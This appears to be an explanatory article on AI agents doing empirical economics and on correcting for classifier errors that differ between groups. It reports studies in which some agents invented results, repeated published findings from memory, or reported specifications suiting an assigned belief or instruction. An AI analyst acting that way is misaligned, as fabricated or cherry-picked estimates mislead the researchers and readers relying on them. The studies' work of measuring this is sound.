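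The same problem arises when studies control for schooling while comparing social classes, or for neighbourhood while comparing races. An agent may be especially prone to it if it judges regressions by how closely they fit the data, since controlling for a person's job will nearly always improve the fit. A careful economist might also control for the job, but she would be more likely to know that she had changed the question.

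### Five thousand runs

Human analysts often reach different answers from the same data. In one study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave the same data to AI analysts. They also used a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys with a question about television news and political views. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and made every other choice alone. The agents ran on four models from the Claude and Qwen families. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%).

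The approved runs still varied widely in their effect sizes and in their conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. In the election surveys, even the direction of the effects varied. In the soccer data, the agents differed in the type of regression they used, how they calculated uncertainty and how they handled the rarity of red cards.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions, from encouraging scepticism to pressing the agent to find support for the hypothesis. Between these extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 in the programming trial, with the soccer data in between. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with instructions that pressed hardest for support, compared with 23% of those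 with neutral instructions, which reduced the effect of the instructions but did not remove it.

The errors in a wide spread of results may cancel out on average, so the spread alone isn't a bias. It becomes one when someone runs many analyses and publishes the one they like, or when the agent does this for them.

In early tests, some agents invented their results, and others repeated the published findings on referees from memory without analysing the data. The second failure matters for research on race and gender because a model's training data will include many earlier findings on both. An agent that repeats the usual answer would miss a gap that had closed or recently opened.

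### Assigned beliefs

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether an agent's assigned beliefs affect its results when nobody asks for a particular answer. One of its four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Forty-two human teams had already analysed the same international survey data, and their results tended to match their views on immigration.

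Miao and colleagues gave 20 agents a short statement of a pro-immigration belief and gave another 20 a short statement of an anti-immigration belief. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

Among the human teams, the two camps' estimates of how much a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population changes support for welfare differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. The agents' results also looked more certain than the humans', and the difference between the camps in statistical significance, measured by Z-statistics, was nearly nine times as large among agents.

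The records of each run show how the gap arose. In the first round, the two sets of agents got nearly identical results but interpreted them differently. One anti-immigration agent found a negative relationship and treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent with almost the same estimate blamed differences between countries and decided to control for them. The pro-immigration agents also more often measured immigration by new arrivals instead of the total number of migrants, which tended to give positive estimates. At the end, agents on both sides tended to report a specification that suited their belief.

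Real differences in the data can't explain the whole gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, breaking any true link with support for welfare, a gap of 0.008 remained.

Across all four questions, 137 of 160 reports (86%) passed a review by a different AI model, and 31 of a sample of 40 (78%) got approval from most of their human reviewers. These pass rates are weaker evidence of sound work than they seem, because the human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly and judged a summary of the chosen specification without seeing the 99 that the agent had left out. Readers of published articles usually see no more than that.

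The two studies seem to disagree about how much a stated belief matters, perhaps because their searches differed in length. Bertran and colleagues asked each agent for one analysis, while Miao and colleagues made each agent try 100 and pick one. Beliefs made almost no difference in the first round of Miao and colleagues' study either. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models and measured the effect differently.

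In the pay-gap example, an agent that believed discrimination was rare could control for the job and report a 5% gap, while one that believed it was common could leave the job out and report a 25% gap. A reviewer might accept both reports. The experiment on immigration makes this plausible, but neither study tested it.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the results that other reasonable analyses would have given. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value:

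m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

A p-value measures how often new samples, analyzed the same way, would give a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The m-value instead keeps the same data and varies the analysis. If 20 out of 1,000 reasonable specifications give an estimate at least as high as the published one, m is 2 × 20/1,000 = 0.04.

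To get the other analyses, the researchers have agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the data, log every specification and discard those that fail review. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 specifications and cost about $100. The estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, and 71% were negative. The range of the middle 95% of estimates was 2.8 times as wide as a typical 95% confidence interval, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling did.

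The researchers calculated m-values for 897 results from the human teams. If those results had been typical of the agents' specifications, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. Part of the gap may come from the agents' limited range of models. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and an ordinary human result can look extreme when the set of alternatives is too narrow.

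In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about the American stock market. The agents made many of the same choices as human researchers but over a narrower range. Different models also consistently chose particular measures. If many economists rely on the same model, its choices could push all their studies in the same direction, whereas the habits of separate researchers partly cancel out.

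Agreement between agents can be misleading too. In the same experiment, written AI peer review left the spread of results almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread sharply, but largely because the agents copied those reports.

An unusual result may still be correct. Suppose agents produce 1,000 specifications for the pay-gap question. Of these, 980 control for the job and give a gap of about 5%, while 20 leave it out and give a gap of 25%. The raw gap of 25% then has an m-value of 0.04 and looks like an outlier, even though it correctly measures how much less women earn. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing the estimand first and comparing only analyses that estimate it.

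### Cheaper checks

Agents that can search for a convenient result can also check published ones. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), an LLM reran the data and code behind 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices, but a discrepancy isn't necessarily serious, so this isn't a count of wrong articles. For 496 articles, the LLM made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy, and for 923 it proposed an extension that fitted the original aims and assumptions. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

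The same workflow tested how much results depend on a few observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Few research teams would have had time to run this test on so many articles. The test should be especially useful for estimates about small groups, where one unusual person or firm can change the result substantially.

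AI tools can usually reproduce a study's results when the original materials are complete. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted workflow reproduced 87% of 92 studies from start to finish, and that missing materials caused the failures. Older tools needed more supervision. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes a randomised study with earlier versions of ChatGPT. Teams that used the AI as an assistant checked results better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it.

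Agents also make it cheap to run a *multiverse analysis*, which estimates a result under every reasonable combination of analytical choices. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published management studies for tens of dollars each. One agent listed the possible choices, a second judged which were valid before anyone saw an estimate, a third ran them, and a fourth checked the work. The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, but the share of valid specifications that supported the published conclusion varied greatly from paper to paper.

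In one of the ten, the second agent rejected the paper's sample because the authors had selected it using a variable that the treatment could affect. This is similar to controlling for occupation when discrimination affects which jobs people get. An agent can therefore detect this kind of mistake, at least when it is asked to look for invalid choices.

The same researchers covered 324 finance papers in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For the average claim, 68% of the specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. The papers didn't mention 42% of the choices that the agents rated as most threatening to the papers' claims. Some of this fragility may come from the agents, which reproduced only 42% of the main estimates and usually had to rebuild the data. Gao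 and Xiao point out that a sound result needn't hold in every reasonable specification, since some add noise or change what the estimate measures.

A complete log of the search would help readers judge a result. Human researchers rarely record every regression they try and abandon, but an agent can save each one automatically. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines such a log with a *holdout test*, in which the researcher sets some data aside until the search has ended. A pattern the agent found by chance will usually disappear in the holdout data. But the test won't reveal an unsuitable control, because the 5% pay gap within jobs would appear in the holdout data too.

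### The Agentic Econ Lab

The Agentic Econ Lab, the open-source system that Dawid and colleagues built, combines several of these safeguards. Its main checks on an estimate are:

1. **Review before results.** An agent proposes a specification, and economists review it before anyone has seen an estimate, so they can't choose it for its result. If they reject it, the agent gets one chance to revise it.
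2. **Estimation by fixed rules.** An ordinary program runs the regression and a set of diagnostic tests, and labels weak results "fragile". The language model can explain this verdict but can't change it.
3. **A list of attempts.** The system records every specification it fits and includes them all in the report.
4. **Number tracing.** Another program looks for each number in the draft among the results of earlier steps. In the demonstration run it traced 315 of 332 numbers, and the rest were exempt, nearly all of them small whole numbers.
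5. **A record of origins.** The system logs every call to a model and every hand-off between stages, so a reader can trace a result back to the data and decisions behind it.

The system also labels any data series that serves as a proxy and keeps the label through to the final report. If it can't retrieve a series and simulates the data instead, it leaves that series out of the regression.

These checks make mistakes easier to find but don't necessarily prevent them. If the reviewers reject both the first specification and its revision, the system estimates the first one anyway and records their objections. Dawid and colleagues ran the system 26 times, with three language models in place of the economists. The models rejected both versions every time, but the system still produced an estimate in 23 runs. In the other three, the estimation program did not run the specification because there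 was too little data, and the system wrote its report without an estimate.

Number tracing shows that a number appears in the earlier results, but not that the report uses it correctly, as Dawid and colleagues acknowledge. A report that called the 5% gap within jobs "the pay gap" would pass this check.

Dawid and colleagues rely on human economists to watch for bias by class, race and gender at every stage. They also ask economists to check whether the literature search favours work that is already visible and heavily cited. But the system has no automatic test for bias against a group, and none of the 14 qualities they evaluate measures it. Language models replaced the economists in all 26 runs, and every run started from the same topic in macroeconomics and monetary policy, so the evaluation doesn't show whether human economists would catch such bias.

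### Race, gender and class

No published study appears to have measured whether AI analysts skew economic results by race, gender or class. Bertran and colleagues come close with the data on referees and skin tone, but they measured how much the agents disagreed and how instructions affected them, not whether agents tend to understate or overstate racial bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests agents for discrimination in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, but not in research estimates.

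The direction of any skew is hard to predict from other tests of language models. Törnberg's name and dialect tests found opposite skews on hireability, and choosing control variables is a different task from rating a person.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could create a dataset with known levels of discrimination in hiring and pay, ask many agents to estimate the pay gap, then swap the labels "women" and "men" and ask again. If agents controlled for the job more often when women were the lower-paid group, their choices would depend on which gender was paid less. Shuffling the labels at random, as Miao and colleagues did with immigration, would show whether agents also report gaps that don't exist.

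## How can estimates be corrected when errors differ between groups?

In the hardship example from the first section, the classifier flagged 22% of households in group A and 30% in group B, although 20% of each group were actually in hardship. An AI analyst could run every reasonable regression on these data and still find a gap that doesn't exist, because the error is in the flags and better controls can't fix it.

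Researchers can correct the estimates with a small amount of accurate data. The researcher picks some households at random and finds out by a method she trusts, such as a long interview, whether they are in hardship. Comparing the answers from this *validation sample* with the classifier's flags shows how far off the classifier is on average, and she subtracts that error from the estimate based on all households' flags. The same procedure works for a language model's labels, a map's wealth estimates or a digital twin's answers. Survey statisticians have long used a version called the difference estimator, and in the early 1990s economists used validation data to study errors in reported earnings.

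### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the idea into a method that works with any machine-learning model. For an average, the formula is

corrected average = average prediction in the unchecked data − average of (prediction − true value) in the validation sample

In the hardship example, the average error is +2 points in group A and +10 in group B. Subtracting these errors from the estimates gives 22 − 2 = 20% for group A and 30 − 10 = 20% for group B, so the gap disappears.

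The researcher doesn't have to know how the model works or assume that it is accurate. But the validation sample must resemble the rest of the data and must not have been used to build the model. If she rewrites a prompt until it does well on 200 texts, then measures the error on the same 200, she will probably underestimate the error, so she needs separate texts for testing prompts.

The correction is itself an estimate, so it adds uncertainty:

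standard error = √(variance of the errors / number of checked cases + variance of the predictions / number of unchecked cases)

With hundreds of thousands of unchecked households, the second term is close to zero. The standard errors below omit it, and so treat the unchecked sample as if it had no sampling error. If the researcher used only the checked households, her standard error would depend on how much hardship itself varies. The predictions therefore reduce the standard error when their errors vary less than hardship does.

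Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two approaches on six problems, including ones about galaxies and health insurance. With predictions, they needed 15% to 60% fewer checked cases to establish a result. In Californian census data, for example, they needed 177 people instead of 282 to show that income rises by more than $800 with each year of age. When they treated the predictions as true, their intervals missed the right answer on all six problems.

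A poor model can make the estimate less precise. If the classifier wrongly flagged 25% of group B's other households instead of 15%, its errors would vary more than hardship does, and the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the flags. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less informative.

### One correction for everyone leaves the gap in place

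Suppose the researcher checks 200 households in each group but calculates a single average error for all 400, which comes to 6 points. Subtracting it from both rates gives 16% and 24%. The overall average is now right, at 20%, but the false gap is still 8 points, because subtracting the same number from both rates doesn't change the difference between them.

A more elaborate pooled correction can do worse. Across the two groups together, the classifier misses 10% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A standard formula uses these two rates to work back from the observed rate to the true one:

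corrected rate = (observed rate − share wrongly flagged) / (1 − share missed − share wrongly flagged)

This gives 12/0.8 = 15% for group A and 20/0.8 = 25% for group B, so the false gap grows to 10 points. A paper can therefore truthfully report that it corrected for classification error with a validation sample and still mislead readers about the groups. The formula works if she uses each group's own error rates.

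### How many households to check

Separate corrections need enough checked cases in each group. Here are three ways to divide 400 checks, with the standard error of the gap in percentage points:

| Checked in A | Checked in B | Flags plus checks | Checks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 360 | 40 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 160 | 240 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The middle row is roughly what a simple random sample gives when group B is a tenth of the population. The 95% interval then extends more than 11 points on either side of the corrected gap, so the researcher usually couldn't rule out the false 8-point gap she set out to remove. With 200 households checked in each group, the interval extends 6 points on either side. She would have to check about 1,440 households instead of 400 to get the same precision from a simple random sample.

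So researchers must oversample small groups. Even if the groups are equally large, the best division gives slightly more checks to group B, because the classifier's errors vary more there. An equal split is nearly as good.

The classifier's flags improve the estimate least for the group it classifies least accurately. With 200 checks in each group, adding the flags cuts the standard error of group A's hardship rate from 2.8 points to 1.7, but group B's only to 2.5. Applying the *PPI++* weighting separately in each group would help group B more and reduce the standard error of the gap from 3.1 points to about 2.7.

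Even 400 well-chosen checks leave a lot of uncertainty. If group B's true rate were 5 points higher, the unweighted method would find a statistically significant gap only a little over a third of the time. A margin of error of 2 points would require about 1,900 checks in each group. Correction removes the false gap, but a researcher with a small budget may have to report that she can't tell whether a real one exists.

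### Correcting a regression

Economists usually want a regression coefficient rather than a simple average. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan explain the correction for a language model's labels in the December 2025 version of *Large Language Models*. When the label is the outcome, the researcher runs two regressions:

corrected coefficient = coefficient from the model's labels − coefficient from regressing the errors on the same variables

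She runs the first on the large sample and the second on the validation sample. In the hardship example, regressing the flag on membership of group B gives 8 points. Regressing the error on it also gives about 8, so the corrected gap is about zero. If she leaves group membership out of the error regression, she is back to the pooled correction. (The paper's main formula has a plus sign, but its text and appendix subtract. Adding would turn the false gap of 8 points into one of 16.)

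The three economists tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress. Trained annotators had already sorted the bills into policy areas such as health and defence, so the economists could compare every result with one based on human labels. They had four OpenAI models label 10,000 bills, using many different prompts. They then estimated how a bill's topic relates to its sponsor's party and ideology, and to whether it began in the Senate.

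For each combination of topic, variable, model and prompt, they drew 5,000 bills, kept the human labels for a random 250 and calculated the coefficient with and without the correction. They repeated this 1,000 times. A 95% confidence interval should contain the right answer 95% of the time. The table gives the actual share for the median combination, and for one near the bottom (the 5th percentile):

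| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, 5th percentile | Corrected, median | Corrected, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

With GPT-4o or GPT-5 mini, the intervals were often reliable even without the correction, but a researcher couldn't have known whether that was true for her own topic. After correction, the choice of model hardly affected how reliable the intervals were.

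The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. This advantage mostly disappeared once the validation sample reached 1,250 bills. With only 125 bills, the correction still removed nearly all the bias, but the intervals were somewhat too narrow, containing the right answer only about 90% of the time. Both parties sponsor many bills, so the test doesn't show how well the correction works for a small minority.

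The correction also weakens one motive for trying many prompts. After correction, every prompt gives an estimate of the result that human labels would have given, rather than of something that depends on the prompt's own errors. The estimates will still differ by chance, and a determined researcher could pick the most convenient one, but she has less variation to choose from.

None of this requires much programming, and Fang and colleagues include it among the ordinary steps of LLM annotation. Most of the work is reading the complaints, which takes about 13 hours for 400 complaints at two minutes each.

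### Keeping track of who gets checked

A researcher who oversamples a small group has to correct for it when she also wants a figure for the whole population. Suppose group B is a tenth of the population, and she checks 200 households in each group. The average error is 2 points in group A and 10 in group B. The plain average of the 400 errors is 6 points, but weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points.

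*Design-based supervised learning* does this for each case separately. Egami and co-authors, who introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), replace the outcome with a corrected value. An unchecked case keeps its prediction. For a checked case,

corrected value = prediction + (true value − prediction) / chance of being checked

If the classifier wrongly flags ten households and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being checked, on average nine keep the value 1 and the one that is checked gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. That value makes no sense for one household, but the ten values add up to zero, which is the right total. The researcher can then use the corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

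The method is "design-based" because it relies on how the researcher chose the cases to check and requires no assumptions about the model's errors. She can check more cases from a small group, or more texts that look difficult, as long as she records each case's chance of selection.

In one of the team's simulations, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The corrected intervals were reliable. In tests on 18 datasets, the method was also about as accurate overall as alternatives that don't guarantee reliable intervals.

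The researcher must know each household's chance of being checked. Suppose the researcher selects one household in ten, but only half of those selected in group B answer the door, so the real chance in that group is 1 in 20. If the correction still assumes 1 in 10, then of twenty wrongly flagged households, nineteen keep the value 1 and one gets −9. They add up to 10 instead of zero, so half the error remains. People who are hard to survey are therefore a problem here too, even when the main dataset includes all of them.

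Every case must also have a chance above zero of being checked. A researcher who checks only the cases a model has flagged will never see the ones it missed. For this reason, the usual quality check missed more than half of the remote jobs in Farahat's study of job adverts.

Sometimes nobody knows the chance that a given case was included in the accurate data. Pettersson and colleagues had to leave this method out of their comparison of methods in a study of wealth maps and foreign aid for this reason. Their accurate data came from existing household surveys, and the chance that a place appeared in the data depended on how donors had decided where to send aid, which the researchers didn't know. Collecting their own sample would have been expensive, since such surveys cost millions of dollars.

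### When the trusted measure is biased

A validation sample moves the estimate towards what the validators recorded, including their mistakes. Suppose the interviewers in the hardship study tend to mistake ordinary thrift for distress in group B, and so record a hardship rate of 25% there instead of the true 20%. The classifier's error in group B then appears to be 5 points instead of 10. The corrected rates are 20% in group A and 25% in group B, which leaves a false gap of 5 points. More interviews of the same kind would make this gap look more certain without removing it.

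The same would happen if human coders marked down messages in African American Vernacular English, as the language models in Törnberg's audit did. The researcher could choose coders who know the dialect, or give them matched messages in both dialects to see whether their scores differ.

It helps to decide what counts as a right answer before labeling begins. Ludwig and his co-authors define a right answer as the measurement a researcher would be content to use if she could afford it for every text. If she wouldn't trust her coders' labels on all 50,000 complaints, she shouldn't use them to correct the model's labels.

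### Checks from another place or year

Researchers often want to reuse a validation sample from an earlier study. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two situations in which they can.

In one case, the new population has a different mix of people, but people with given characteristics have the same average outcomes as before. The researcher can then reweight the old sample to match the new mix. In the census example, women had a sampling weight of 0.8 and men 0.2 in the unchecked data, while the checked sample had the ordinary mix, and the reweighted estimate was still correct.

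In the other, the share of true cases has changed, but the model catches and wrongly flags the same proportions as before. Suppose a recession doubles the true hardship rate to 40% in both groups. The classifier now flags 39% of group A and 45% of group B. Subtracting last year's errors of 2 and 10 points gives 37% and 35%, which is a new false gap, in the opposite direction. The formula based on error rates gives the right answer for both groups:

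Group A: (39 − 5) / 0.85 = 40%
Group B: (45 − 15) / 0.75 = 40%

Neither method works if the model's behaviour has changed as well. This could happen if group B's households have moved to a payment app that the classifier can't read, or if a software company alters its model without telling anyone. Ludwig and his co-authors cite a 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt changed from month to month, with no announcement. A researcher who uses a commercial model should have it label the validation sample and the main data at the same time. A sample from one city provides little information about another unless someone has checked at least a few cases in the second city.

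### Small groups within groups

Comparing women and men in each of four ethnic groups means measuring the average error in eight subgroups. If the researcher divides 400 checks equally, each subgroup gets 50. With errors like those in the hardship example, the standard error of the gap between two subgroups' average errors would be about 6 points.

She could save checks by assuming that errors add up, so that the error for minority women is the usual error plus one amount for being a woman and another for being in the minority. The assumption is convenient but can fail. Suppose the true average error is 10 points for minority women and 2 points for minority men, majority women and majority men. In a balanced sample, the additive correction subtracts these amounts:

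| | Actual error | Amount subtracted | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Majority women | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Minority men | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Minority women | 10 | 8 | +2 |

Minority women still appear 4 points worse off than majority women, and two other groups now have errors in a new direction. Errors also combine like this in practice, where the most popular tool for guessing gender from names had a far larger gap in error rates between women and men among Chinese researchers than among researchers as a whole.

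Researchers can choose a few comparisons in advance and focus their checks on those. For the rest, reporting a wide interval is more honest than reporting a precise estimate that depends on errors accumulating.

### Errors in an explanatory variable

All the corrections so far apply when software has measured the outcome. Egami and co-authors' original method covers only that case. When the error is in an explanatory variable, subtracting an average doesn't work, because the error also makes the variable look more spread out than it is. Ludwig and his co-authors correct both parts of the slope. With one explanatory variable,

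corrected slope = (covariance of prediction and outcome − covariance of error and outcome) / (variance of prediction − excess variance)

The excess variance is how much more the predictions vary than the true values do, as measured in the validation sample.

In the first section's example, a year of schooling raised pay by 10% in two groups, but random error reduced the estimates to 8% and 5%. In the first group, predicted schooling has a variance of 5, of which 1 is error, and its covariance with pay is 0.4. Subtracting the error variance gives a corrected slope of 0.4/(5 − 1) = 10%. The same correction in the second group gives 0.1/(2 − 1) = 10%. Multiplying both estimates by 1.25, the factor that corrects the first group, would give 10% and 6.25%, leaving a false difference between the groups.

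This correction is sensitive to mistakes when a group's members differ little from one another. If the researcher estimates the excess variance in the second group as 1.5 instead of 1, the corrected slope rises from 10% to 20%. The same mistake in the first group gives a slope of only 11.4%.

Group membership is often an explanatory variable too. When software has guessed race from names, a researcher can calculate the average error for Black households only if her validation sample records both the outcome and people's own answers about race, and few validation samples record both.

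### Without a validation sample

A researcher using someone else's data may be able to apply a correction calculated by the people who made it. Linear calibration and Tweedie's correction can be used this way for wealth maps, but the map's makers still need accurate survey data to calculate the correction. If nobody has such data, the researcher can examine how wrong her result might be.

One way is to set bounds on the true gap. Suppose the analyst knows only that the hardship classifier is right 90% of the time and that the two groups are equally large. If all the wrong labels fell in one group, they would make up 20% of that group's labels and could shift the gap by up to 20 points either way. The observed gap of 8 points is therefore consistent with a true gap anywhere from −12 to +28 points. These bounds are wide because they assume very little about how the errors are distributed.

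A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how much the classifier's error rates would have to differ between groups to overturn the finding. If hardship were 20% in both groups and the classifier caught the same share of true cases in each, a difference of 10 percentage points in the rate of false flags would produce the whole gap. The researcher can report this number and discuss whether it is plausible, and readers who know the groups better can judge for themselves. The difference would be more plausible if, for instance, group B's incomes arrive irregularly and the classifier treats irregular income as a warning sign.

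A researcher can also repeat the analysis with several models and prompts. Ludwig and his co-authors had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to share prices. For the link between good news and ten-day returns, the middle 90% of estimates ran from −1.6 to +1.2, a range too wide for a researcher to trust any single estimate.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence because the models have learned from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. In the literacy trial that Yang and Wang reanalysed, the estimates from all eight models differed in the same direction from the estimate based on human scores. Such shared errors make it hard to treat two models as independent and use one to correct the other, as economists sometimes do with two noisy measurements of the same thing.

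Ludwig and his co-authors object to treating the model's labels themselves as the object of study, which would rule out error by definition. They argue that economists care about the concept behind the label, and that a finding defined by one model's output would be open to question each time a company released a new model. They accept that some concepts are too vague for anyone to say what a correct label would be. In those cases they recommend comparing the model's labels with experts' labels to find where they disagree, which still requires people to read some of the texts.

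## How do researchers check who gains and who loses?

A *distributional check* is any test of how errors, effects, costs or benefits differ between groups. A study of a policy needs one check for the software's errors and another for the policy's effects. Researchers can use a validation sample to correct an estimate and to see which groups the software gets wrong, but they have to test separately whom the policy helps. An estimate that a reform made poor households poorer may be accurate, or it may come from faulty software when the reform harmed nobody.

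### Error tables

The basic audit is a table that gives, for each group, the share of true cases the software missed and the share of other cases it wrongly flagged. In the hardship example, it would show 10% missed in both groups, but 5% wrongly flagged in group A and 15% in group B.

Combining characteristics can reveal errors that don't show up in broader groups. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will die, and divided the patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The model identified between 33% and 100% of the deaths, depending on the combination. Some of that range is noise, because many combinations included few deaths. The median combination had about 45 patients, but the median number of deaths was only five, and with five deaths the share identified can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. To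 judge whether a group is large enough to audit, researchers therefore need to count its true cases, in this example deaths, as well as its members.

Auditors deal with small groups in different ways. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for such audits, lets the user set a minimum group size. This keeps noisy results out of the report, but readers may assume that the audited software works well for the groups left out. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of software used in approving medical treatments, has a better rule. For each comparison, the company calculated its chance of detecting a gap large enough to matter. It concluded that there was no meaningful gap only if that chance was at least 80%, and otherwise called the result inconclusive. This distinction matters because a test can miss a real gap when the group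 is small. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same planted gap about 9% of the time in a group of five people and 95% of the time in a group of 120.

The choice of groups also affects what an audit finds. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends choosing the groups in advance, based on the decision the research will inform, and reporting the result for the worst-served group alongside the average.

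A more accurate model isn't necessarily fairer to each group. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), flexible machine-learning models often had smaller overall errors than a linear regression, but not always less bias within groups defined by gender and ethnicity. If a linear regression includes an indicator for being a woman, its errors average exactly zero for women and for men in the data used to fit it. But with separate indicators for gender and ethnicity, its errors may not average zero for minority women, just as additive corrections can fail for them.

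### Swapping the cue, and comparing like with like

When nobody knows the right answers, a researcher can change only the identity cue, as Törnberg did with names and dialects, and see whether the software's output changes. The test is easy to run, and any difference must come from the cue. But it covers only the cue being swapped, and the name test did not show how harshly the models would treat dialect. It also misses errors unrelated to identity cues. If a model misses hidden fees in short complaints, and poor customers write shorter ones, swapping the names will show no difference.

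A table of error rates by group can show that a model is less accurate for one group, but not why. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of short complaints and 95% of long ones correctly, regardless of who wrote them. If 20% of group A's complaints and 60% of group B's are short, its accuracy is 92% for A and 86% for B. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. They recommend also comparing similar cases, for instance by reweighting group B's complaints to match group A's mix of lengths, which would eliminate the accuracy gap in this example.

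That comparison helps a developer decide what to repair. An economist estimating how often each group complains about hidden fees still has to correct for the raw difference in errors, because that difference makes her estimate wrong whether length or identity caused it. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if the audited cases don't represent the population, neither kind of comparison is reliable without assumptions about how people ended up in the data.

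### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Some software gives each household a probability of hardship instead of a flag. The scores are calibrated within groups if, in every group, households that score 80% have an 80% chance of hardship. This seems a natural standard of fairness, as does making the same share of mistakes in each group, but in general no score can meet both.

Suppose a model gives every household a score of either 80% or 20%, and a city flags those with 80%:

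| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households with a score of 80% | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, in hardship | 400 | 160 |
| Households with a score of 20% | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, in hardship | 100 | 160 |
| True hardship rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of hardship cases missed | 20% | 50% |
| Share of other households wrongly flagged | 20% | 6% |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, but the city misses half of the struggling households in group B and only a fifth of those in group A.

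Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. Let x be the average score of households in hardship and y the average score of the others, and suppose that both are the same in each group. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its true rate, so

Group A: 0.50x + 0.50y = 0.50
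Group B: 0.32x + 0.68y = 0.32

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model predicts perfectly. If the two groups had the same true rate, the equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. Outside these two cases, calibration and equal average scores can't both hold. Kleinberg and colleagues show that they can't even hold approximately unless prediction is nearly perfect or the true rates are nearly equal. The result applies whether people or software assign the scores.

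Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for flags:

share wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − share missed)

Here p is the group's true rate and v is the share of flagged people who are true cases. In the data on COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If v and the share missed were the same for both groups, the formula would give a rate of false flags about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. So when reoffending rates differ this much, the equal reliability that the tool's defenders pointed to leads to the kind of imbalance that ProPublica found.

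An economist who only wants each group's hardship rate is in an easier position, because she doesn't have to treat any household as a case or a non-case. These are the rates she would report from different kinds of output:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Average of the calibrated scores | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
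| A classifier that misses 20% and wrongly flags 20% in both groups | 50% | 39% | 11 points |

The classifier with equal error rates would pass many fairness audits, but it understates the gap by more than a third. As with a language model's labels, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the errors cancel within each group. Computer scientists call this property *multiaccuracy*, and calibration within groups guarantees it.

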